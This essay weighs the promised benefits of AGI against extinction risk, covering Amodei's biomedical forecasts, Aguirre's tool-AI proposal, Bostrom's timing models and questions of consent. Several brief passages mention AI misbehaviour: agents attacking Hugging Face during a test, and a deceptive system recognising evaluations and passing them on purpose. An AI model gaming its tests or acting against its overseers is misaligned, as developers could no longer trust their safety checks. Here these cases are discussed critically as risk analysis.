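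Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out the positive case in detail. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That progress might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95%, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150.

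He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing or cheap genome sequencing. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries would come at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

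This evidence has other explanations. Scientists who make one famous discovery attract money and good students, which help them make the next. The delay with CRISPR was partly due to missing facts, not just a failure to connect known ones. For most of that time nobody knew what the sequences did, and researchers had to run experiments to find out. In 2007 they showed that bacteria use the sequences as an immune system.

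Some of Amodei's forecasts also go beyond the trends he wants to speed up. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but he acknowledges that this was mostly because fewer children died, which makes it a poor guide to whether anyone can slow ageing.

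### Clinical trials

Amodei doesn't think intelligence can overcome every obstacle. Cells grow only so fast, the necessary data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people have laws and habits that AI should respect. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year.

Human trials are among the longest delays. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since detecting a small benefit takes a large study. When something works very well, approval can be quick. It took nine months for the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19.

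The statistics support him up to a point. Under the usual formula, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients to show that the drug works. But a better drug doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients. The Covid trials also finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading fast. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's might have to wait years to see who developed the disease, unless they found an early sign that reliably predicted it.

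Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with 5 for discovery and laboratory work and 7 for trials and approval. Suppose AGI then makes the discovery stage ten times as fast and finds ten times as many drugs. Until the first of these reaches patients, older projects keep supplying drugs at the old rate.

| Trials and approval | First drug from AGI | New drugs in the first decade, in years' worth at the old rate |
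|---|---|---|
| 7 years | After 7.5 years | 32.5 |
| 3 years | After 3.5 years | 68.5 |
| 1 year | After 1.5 years | 86.5 |

Only the shorter trials produce the 50 to 100 years of progress that Amodei predicts, and even these figures assume that hospitals could run ten times as many trials at once. Slow trials would delay the benefits but not prevent them, because many projects can run in parallel. The length of the delay would depend at least as much on regulators and hospitals as on the AI's ability.

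### Energy, growth and other global risks

*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses "root node" problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants to use AI on several of them, including fusion and materials design. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 to 15 years, with new materials that help solve the energy crisis through fusion or solar power. The idea is that AI can search through far more possible materials than anyone could make and test.

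A better material would make energy cheaper only after companies had found sites, got permission and built the power stations. Amodei himself lists nuclear power among technologies that work well but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back.

He is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because economies depend more on people and their institutions. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. The first half has a precedent, since several East Asian economies grew about 10% a year in the late twentieth century.

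Amodei says that growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output is about $2,000 per person, to China's current level of about $13,000 in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the upper end of his range is plausible, and population growth would delay it further. Corruption and weak institutions could prevent it altogether. Amodei also points out that many existing health treatments still haven't reached everyone who needs them, and inventing better ones wouldn't by itself solve that problem.

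By speeding up research, AGI could also protect people against other global risks. It might help scientists develop vaccines soon after an outbreak, or find cheap ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The argument is strongest for natural dangers and weaker for threats such as terrorism, because terrorists can use the research too. Aguirre makes a similar point when he calls technologies created by AI "strongly double-edged". Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will by its nature favour peace or democracy, since both sides in a conflict can use it.

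### What AI had achieved by late 2026

Amodei's forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after AI as capable as he describes exists, so results up to December 2026 can't refute it, but they can show where progress has started.

The best evidence comes from mathematics, where independent programs have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't meet every test of scientific ability, though, because it answered a question that Bernhard Riemann had asked in 1859. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said that AI still lacked true creativity, and that coming up with a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis was much harder than solving a difficult problem.

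DeepMind's AlphaFold is a well-established success in medical research. Hassabis and Manyika write that it predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, which researchers anywhere can look up for free, and Hassabis received a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024. But knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a treatment. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis makes the much larger claim that AGI could lead to "curing maybe all diseases". This is a hope, and he expresses it while also running a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs.

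The evidence on economic growth is much weaker. Even if Anthropic's staff are right about their own productivity, faster programmers don't necessarily make the whole economy grow faster. Amodei accepts that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. His forecasts may still be right, but results that outsiders have checked deserve much more weight.

### The case against taking large risks for superintelligence

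*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, argues that the benefits of superintelligence are too uncertain to justify substantial risks. It mainly argues against the proposal to speed up AI development despite its energy use, in the hope that superintelligence will fix the climate.

The argument starts from the idea that intelligence has many dimensions. Bats and chimpanzees are each good at what they need to do, and neither would necessarily benefit from another kind of intelligence. A machine with every possible cognitive ability might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might take too long to compute an answer to climate change for the answer to be useful. A more limited superintelligence would be easier to build, but it might lack the abilities needed to solve climate change.

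Even a suitable machine might not help much, because problems such as climate change require huge numbers of people to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to be effective, affordable, morally acceptable and quick, and perhaps none exists. Trying to build the machine would also make climate change worse.

This is a good argument against accepting a definite harm now in exchange for an unspecified solution later, but it is less convincing as evidence that the benefits are unlikely. Better technology can reduce the need for cooperation, since people buy cheap solar panels to save money whether or not they care about the climate. The chapter also finds no good reason to assume that fluency in language could lead to scientific creativity, but the Riemann proof is some evidence that it can, at least in mathematics. Finally, the chapter calls the risk unacceptable without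 estimating how much warming AI development would add, which matters a great deal to that judgment.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* is more favourable to human-level AGI, which could take over dangerous work and drudgery, and accepts that these benefits may justify some risk. This position is hard to maintain if AGI would soon lead to superintelligence.

### Aguirre's alternative

Aguirre thinks people can get most of the benefits without AGI, from tools that lack at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant could be general and autonomous but not very capable. Another tool could be highly capable and general but passive, giving advice and leaving people to act on it.

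To prevent superintelligence, he would limit the total computation behind any model's output to 10^27 operations, and a model's running speed to 10^20 operations a second. No system had used that much total computation when he wrote in March 2025. He concedes that the limit might not last. If developers needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance, as one study found for image recognition, governments would have to lower the limit tenfold every two and a half years to keep the same systems out of reach.

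He doesn't expect these limits to stop AGI, so he would also change liability law. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. In some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers of narrow, weak or passive systems could qualify for a "safe harbor", under which the ordinary rules would apply. He hopes companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it safe.

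### What specialised systems can do for drug discovery

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much a narrow system can achieve. A typical protein could in principle fold into about 10^300 shapes, far too many to check. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over several decades, and AlphaFold learned from these to predict a new one within seconds. It solved a fifty-year-old problem without setting its own goals or using knowledge from the rest of medicine.

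Hassabis and Manyika say a problem is suitable for today's AI if it has a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Finding a molecule that binds to a known protein can meet all three conditions, but other stages of drug discovery meet them less well.

| Stage | What specialised systems could do | What they would leave undone |
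|---|---|---|
| Choose a target in the body | Find links between genes and diseases | Show that changing the target would stop the disease |
| Find a molecule | Predict which molecules bind to the target | Confirm the prediction in a laboratory |
| Predict its effects | Warn of side effects that resemble known ones | Predict the chains of reactions in a whole cell or body |
| Test it on people | Help to select patients and doses | Give people the drug and wait |

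AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules interact. Hassabis hopes eventually to simulate a whole cell, perhaps starting with yeast, so that scientists could run most experiments on a computer and use the laboratory to check the results. For Alzheimer's disease, the harder problem may be choosing what a drug should target, because researchers still don't understand exactly how the protein beta-amyloid is involved.

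Amodei wants a much broader system than AlphaFold, a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, designs experiments and directs laboratory robots or people. Such a system could work on every stage in the table, including those with little data and no obvious measure of success. This breadth is the best reason to think that some medical benefits need general intelligence. It is a weaker reason to give the system autonomy, because a passive general model could suggest the same experiments and scientists could decide which ones to run.

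Requiring human approval would slow the research. Suppose an AI does an hour of a scientist's work in 36 seconds, but a person then spends six minutes checking it. The work is then about 9 times as fast as the scientist's, rather than 100 times. But in the 12-year example, making discovery 100 times as fast rather than 10 times would save less than half a year, because trials take up most of the remaining time. Full autonomy might also produce more candidate drugs, but the extra candidates would be useful only if hospitals could test them. So the bottlenecks that make Amodei's timetable doubtful also make tools a better substitute for AGI.

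Hassabis's own timetable partly supports this view. He told Manyika that for the next decade or so people should think of AI as a tool, with human experts supplying the hypotheses. He expects AI to make those experts perhaps 10 or 100 times as efficient and to bring about his golden era. Much of what he hopes for might therefore arrive without autonomous AGI, though these tools could still be more general than AlphaFold.

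### Whether tools would stay tools

Companies have strong reasons to turn tools into agents. A laboratory with an AI that only makes suggestions has to pay people to carry them out. A rival that lets the AI order chemicals, run the robots and choose the next experiment saves those wages and can work all night. Aguirre himself reports that major companies were devoting vast resources to autonomous systems, and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

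Turning a general model that answers questions into an agent can take little technical work. Developers can run it in a loop, connect it to other software and feed the results back to it. A law that allowed highly capable, general and passive models would therefore leave companies close to the combination that Aguirre fears. Narrow tools are safer in this respect, since putting AlphaFold in a loop wouldn't enable it to run a company.

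*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* objects, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy, because only a system that is free to set goals and look for information can solve problems that people can't. AlphaFold is a clear counterexample for problems that people have already defined. The argument is more plausible for open-ended research, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to ask.

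Aguirre proposes strict liability to counter the commercial pressure, because it would make autonomy more expensive in the most dangerous systems. It might work well for accidents that a company could afford to pay for. But a disaster that cost more than the company was worth would bankrupt it, so the threat of further damages wouldn't be an extra deterrent. He therefore also wants courts to be able to halt dangerous projects, and regulators to require proof of safety before developers build the most capable systems. Governments that couldn't enforce such rules would probably struggle to enforce a ban on AGI too, so commercial pressure is a problem for restraint in general as well as for tool AI.

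### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal even for people who want ambitious research. They describe six traps, all of which they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people seem to share a goal because they use the same word, when they mean different things by it.
- Supercharging bad science: a vague goal lets researchers present a wide variety of results as progress towards it.
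- Presuming value-neutrality: people treat the goal as purely technical, although deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves moral and political choices.
- Goal lottery: luck, fashion or money leads a field to adopt a goal that has little merit.
- Generality debt: developers promise a system that can do everything, and so put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: the people a system will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in what researchers try to build.

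One of their examples shows how a definition can hide a choice of values. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A successful advertising system could contribute far more to that total than a cheap cure for a disease of the very poor, which would add almost nothing.

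Defenders of AGI as a goal reply that a single large aim can unify the field, and that better definitions can avoid the traps. Morris and her colleagues, for instance, separate disagreements about goals from those about predictions and risks, and model their levels of AGI on the levels used for self-driving cars. DeepMind's mission, which Aguirre quotes, is "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". This suggests a further defence, that a general method would be worth more than any single discovery because people could use it repeatedly. DeepMind also built AlphaFold, so aiming at AGI doesn't prevent useful specialised work and may attract people who do it well.

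Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that someone might find an account of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think the terms "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them, and they prefer many specific goals to a single one. If the field must have a shared goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is even less specific than AGI, and people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about what AGI is.

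Their case for specific goals is much stronger. Outsiders can understand a goal such as a malaria vaccine that works after one dose, and they can tell whether researchers have reached it. A list of such goals might miss discoveries nobody thought to ask for, but governments and universities can fund open-ended research without making AGI its purpose. The objection is less useful as an argument against building AGI, because a company could drop the term and go on building the same system.

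## How much risk could the benefits justify?

Even if only superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, people would still have to decide how large a chance of extinction to accept for those benefits. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects this comparison because people will die even if they don't build it. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within several decades. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

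His paper takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. It leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, for later work.

### The basic calculation

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He then supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching a superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

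(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or in other words as long as x is below about 97%. If success would bring only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is about 33%.

The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. Launching is then better than never launching if

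x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

For example, if success brought 60 years and made each of them twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%.

The 97% limit assumes that a successful launch would let people live for 1,400 years, but the limit can stay high even if that lifespan is unlikely. If the chance of it is only 10%, and people would otherwise live for 40 years, the average is 176 years and the limit is 77%. If the chance is 1%, the limit is 25%. A sceptic therefore has to think radical life extension extremely unlikely, or object to judging the gamble by average lifespan.

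### Whether to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. This would lower the risk, but some people would die while they waited. Let p be the risk of a launch today and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. Bostrom finds that life expectancy is highest after a wait of

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is zero or less, it is best to launch immediately. In the table below, which applies this formula, a fall of 10% a year means that a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year.

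| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, one person in 40 dies each year and misses the chance of a very long life. When the risk is low, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 2.4 percentage points. Research that reduces the risk very slowly may never meet that threshold, while very fast research soon leaves too little risk to justify more waiting. The best wait is therefore longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace.

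If the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years. The risk is then still 32%, and average life expectancy is 774 years. Waiting 60 years would reduce the risk to about 2%, but 78% of the people alive today would have died by then, and average life expectancy would be only 336 years.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom's assumption that one person in 40 dies each year implies 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. The actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die next year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the actual death rate of about 0.8% implies that people should keep waiting until the risk is about 6%, compared with 19% under Bostrom's assumption. The 6% threshold would rise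 gradually as today's population aged.

### Impatience and caution

The basic calculation values a year of life in 3000 the same as a year of life now. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If they discount future years by 3% a year, the 97% limit falls to 44%. In the timing model, discounting usually favours a longer wait because it reduces the value of the extra centuries. But it can favour an earlier launch if life after superintelligence would be so much better that impatient people wouldn't want to put it off.

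A better life after a successful launch also raises the acceptable risk. If each year would be twice as good, the 44% limit rises to 72%. But no reward is large enough to make an immediate launch best at every level of risk, since waiting might improve the chance of getting it. Even if life after superintelligence were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate should wait if the risk was above 34% and falling by 10% a year.

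People may also be averse to risk. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom models this by giving each additional year of life less value than the one before. His central estimate of risk aversion, taken from health economics, lowers the 72% limit to about 61%. He reports that this much risk aversion somewhat reduces the risk at the best launch date.

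This caution is quite mild. A person with these preferences would refuse the coin toss, but would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death if surviving doubled their remaining years. Many people would surely refuse that too. Health economists' estimates also come from choices between ordinary lengths of life, so they may not apply to a choice between decades and centuries.

### A pause after AGI exists

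Bostrom thinks the best time to pause may be after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. Safety researchers could then test the AGI itself and use it to help with their research, whereas before it exists they can only study weaker systems. He assumes that the risk would fall very quickly for some weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In this strategy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", it can even be worth reaching AGI sooner to start this research.

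The strategy assumes that an AGI is fairly safe until its developers release it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a more capable system might do serious harm before its release. In that case, hurrying towards AGI would shorten the time researchers have to work in relative safety. The strategy also assumes the burst of safety progress, though that assumption is reasonable.

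In another version of the model, developers use tests to decide when to launch. They initially consider risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. If the system passes one test, the developers' average estimate falls to about 20%, even without any safety improvements. They can therefore launch earlier after good results and later after bad ones.

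A deceptive system could undermine this approach by passing the tests on purpose. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that developers can trust their tests only if they already know the system isn't deceiving them. In Bostrom's version, a dangerous system is always more likely to fail than a safe one, so a pass is always evidence of safety. But a pass might provide almost no evidence if the system recognised tests and knew what its developers wanted to see.

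### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. It could drive research underground or into less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could move research into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. Governments might also build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or keep extending it until it became permanent.

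He therefore prefers some kinds of pause to others. A developer with a lead could pause for safety work, and the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more danger of militarisation or of becoming permanent. A well-enforced international ban might avoid militarisation, but it would make permanent abandonment more likely still, because developers would have nowhere else to work. He sees some promise in an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a short time, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

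These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are or compare them with the danger that nobody pauses at all. Some mainly count against careless design. Others, such as a pause that never ends, are harmful only if superintelligence would eventually be worth the risk.

### Whether the average is the right test

A gamble can raise life expectancy even if it will almost certainly kill everyone. With a 96% risk, launching superintelligence raises it from 40 years to 56. Bostrom also lets x stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, killing 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% can live for 1,400 years is worthwhile by the basic calculation, though few people would accept that trade.

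Bostrom has replied to critics that the 97% figure shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not when the risk would be acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing part of the population would leave people with extremely unequal lives, and may be morally different from letting technology advance even if the numbers are the same. These replies are fair about the 97% figure, but most of his later models still use an average, with a modest adjustment for caution, so they can also favour launching at a risk that many people would find appalling.

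The value of very long lives is also open to doubt. Someone might think that a life is roughly complete after 70 years, which would make the rewards smaller and mean that the young have much more to lose than the old. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, though it can't show how much anyone would value another year after living for centuries.

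Ordinary medicine or narrower AI might also lengthen lives, in which case people would lose much less by waiting for AGI and have less reason to take a large risk for superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Living people would then lose about as much by waiting 50 years for a safer AGI as they would now by waiting less than ten. His main models leave out this possibility, and he thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

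### What people care about besides their own lives

In the blog post *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper considers people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their other preferences. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom's results don't show that people would accept the gamble either. Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent.

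Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young man might want an earlier one for the sake of his parents. But people may also want humanity to survive after everyone they know has died, and his calculation includes nothing that offsets this wish.

Even a fairly modest concern for humanity's survival can change the answer. Suppose that each person values it as much as W extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching is then better than never launching only if

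x < 1,360 / (1,400 + W).

If people value humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 49%. If they value it as much as 12,200 years, the limit is 10%. Both figures are large, but they would seem less extraordinary to someone who already counts every year of a 1,400-year lifespan at full value.

Bostrom told critics that he wouldn't necessarily endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible mixed view. He also argues that governments care more about their present citizens than about people who might live in thousands of years. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause", and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

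Philosophers often study one moral view at a time, and Bostrom is entitled to do the same. In his conclusion, he repeats that he leaves the impersonal view aside and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Someone who cited the paper as a reason to speed up AGI development would need a separate argument for leaving out future people.

### What economists' models add

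The acceptable risk is usually much lower if superintelligence makes people rich without making them live longer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that, in each year people use it, raises consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

People should keep using the AI until the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, people should stop when the ratio has risen from 6 to 10, because by then they have too much to lose.

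How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, so there is no limit to how good life can get. If γ is 2 or 3, each doubling improves life by so much less than the one before that the total improvement can never exceed a certain maximum.

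| γ | Years of using the AI | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop immediately in all three cases. The 33% figure therefore depends on a small difference in a risk that nobody can measure precisely.

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth can't justify a large risk of extinction. With Jones's figures, infinite wealth would make life only one-sixth better than it is in the United States today if γ is 2, and one-twelfth better if γ is 3. A single gamble for infinite wealth would then be worthwhile only if the extinction risk was below about 14% in the first case or 8% in the second. A person in a very poor country has more to gain from extra consumption and could reasonably accept a higher risk.

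Jones finds an important exception when AI makes people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does, so people can reasonably accept a large extinction risk in exchange for a large fall in mortality. His model and Bostrom's therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. Much of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence would bring long lives or only higher incomes.

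Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth. A planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion might prefer to do without transformative AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. This changes only if wealth can keep improving life without limit, because the gains can then outweigh the loss of humanity's future. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner count only the risk of an AI takeover, and say that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total.

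Even if building AGI at a given risk is better than never building it, that risk can still be far too high if people could reduce it cheaply. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the $10 million that American agencies typically assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national output a year to reduce the risk is worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. So even someone who accepts the gamble in Bostrom's basic calculation has reason to demand much more safety work first.

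### The taxi and the 2% threshold

Häggström compares a company releasing a powerful AI to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger and two close relatives. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks the company has even more reason for restraint, because nobody knows the risk, billions of lives are at stake, and the company, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people it endangers.

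The jump is foolish because it saves only five minutes, and Häggström acknowledges that AI could do far more good than that. If one of the relatives were having a heart attack, jumping might be reasonable, and the case would be close to Bostrom's operation. But the operation is also an imperfect comparison, because a surgeon can say how often earlier patients survived, and a failed operation kills only one person. These analogies can draw attention to a benefit or a danger, but they can't be used to estimate the size of either.

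The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that AI might save humanity from other threats it already faces. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it would be far below the current risk, which he thinks is at least 10%.

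A 2% limit is much lower than most of Bostrom's, but it can still be dangerous if applied to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk to 2% over 35 releases would limit each one to about 0.06%. The risks may not be fully independent, since a release that goes well is some evidence that similar models are safe. A safe superintelligence might also end later risks. But several companies release new models every year, so any threshold needs to cover the whole series of releases.

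### Comparing extinction with ordinary deaths

A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Ordinary causes kill 170,000 people a day, so they take about 13 years to kill as many. If superintelligence would prevent all ordinary deaths from its first day, waiting 13 years to remove the whole 10% risk would lead to the same expected number of deaths as launching now. If waiting would remove only half the risk, a wait of more than about six and a half years would lead to more expected deaths than launching now.

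This comparison overstates the case for an early launch, because no AI could prevent every death immediately. It also treats all deaths alike, although people who die of ordinary causes are mostly old and extinction would kill every child as well. This difference matters less if superintelligence would have given old people another thousand years too, but it matters a great deal if success would only let people reach a healthy 90.

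The comparison also leaves out everyone who might be born later. Humanity would continue after 13 years of ordinary deaths but not after extinction, so 800 million ordinary deaths are as bad as a 10% chance of extinction only if the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

### Counting future people

On the impersonal view, people who die during a delay are still a loss, but later generations can enjoy the benefits of superintelligence. The main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the term "state risks" for dangers such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, where the total risk grows the longer humanity is exposed. It calls superintelligence a "step risk", because the danger is concentrated around the time when someone first builds it. If superintelligence went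 well, it could protect people from the other dangers.

A delay therefore makes humanity safer if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other risks humanity faces in the meantime. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, delay is worthwhile as long as the other risks add up to less than about 1% a year. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001% a year. Risks from new technologies such as synthetic biology are larger and much harder to estimate, so they could outweigh the benefit of delay.

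The same AI risk can justify very different waits on the two views. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model for existing people, the best wait is eight months. Now suppose the aim is for humanity to survive, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying it each year until a safe superintelligence removes them. The best wait is then about 29 years, by which time the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper showed that very long delays could be best on the impersonal view if they made humanity safer.

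The impersonal view leaves room for building superintelligence eventually. Giving it up permanently would deprive every future generation of the benefits, which might itself count as a drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If the only options were now and never, and the same number of people would be born either way, the impersonal view could accept a very large gamble too. It favours caution mainly because humanity can usually build superintelligence later, though that would be too late for many people now alive.

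Counting future people can also lead to extreme conclusions. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. If he includes Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future people, the figure becomes 10 billion. Häggström is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, and doesn't think the case for caution depends on this, since AI could kill people who are already alive.

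Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about the argument from future generations in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on this argument, because it implies that people should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from them. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and medicine, is enough to show that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. A government could follow this advice without deciding how much future people count, but it would have to decide that before accepting a 5% risk of extinction for the sake of longer lives.

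## Who may impose the risk, and whose interests count?

Suppose a chemist discovers a pill that adds ten years to most people's lives but kills one in every hundred who take it. Many people would think it a good bet. But if the chemist slips the pill into a neighbour's coffee, she wrongs him even if he lives ten years longer. Calculations of acceptable risk add up what people stand to gain and lose, so they leave out the wrong of making the choice for someone else.

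An AGI developer might reply that people put each other at risk all the time. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians without asking their permission. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson allows for this in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's own advantage. Pedestrians benefit from letting people drive because they take buses and buy food that came by lorry, whereas the neighbour and the chemist share no such system.

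### Individual and democratic consent

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström asks whether AI companies should need the same from everyone they endanger, and finds that the idea doesn't transfer well. If each person could refuse, a single objector could stop any project that affects many people, and the technological progress that made societies rich would halt. If people couldn't refuse, then on Hansson's view it would be wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

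Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic politics. This would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject. He wrote in August 2025 that neither existed. He wants this consent even if AI never causes a catastrophe, since success would also disrupt every part of the labour market and change society in ways that people haven't chosen.

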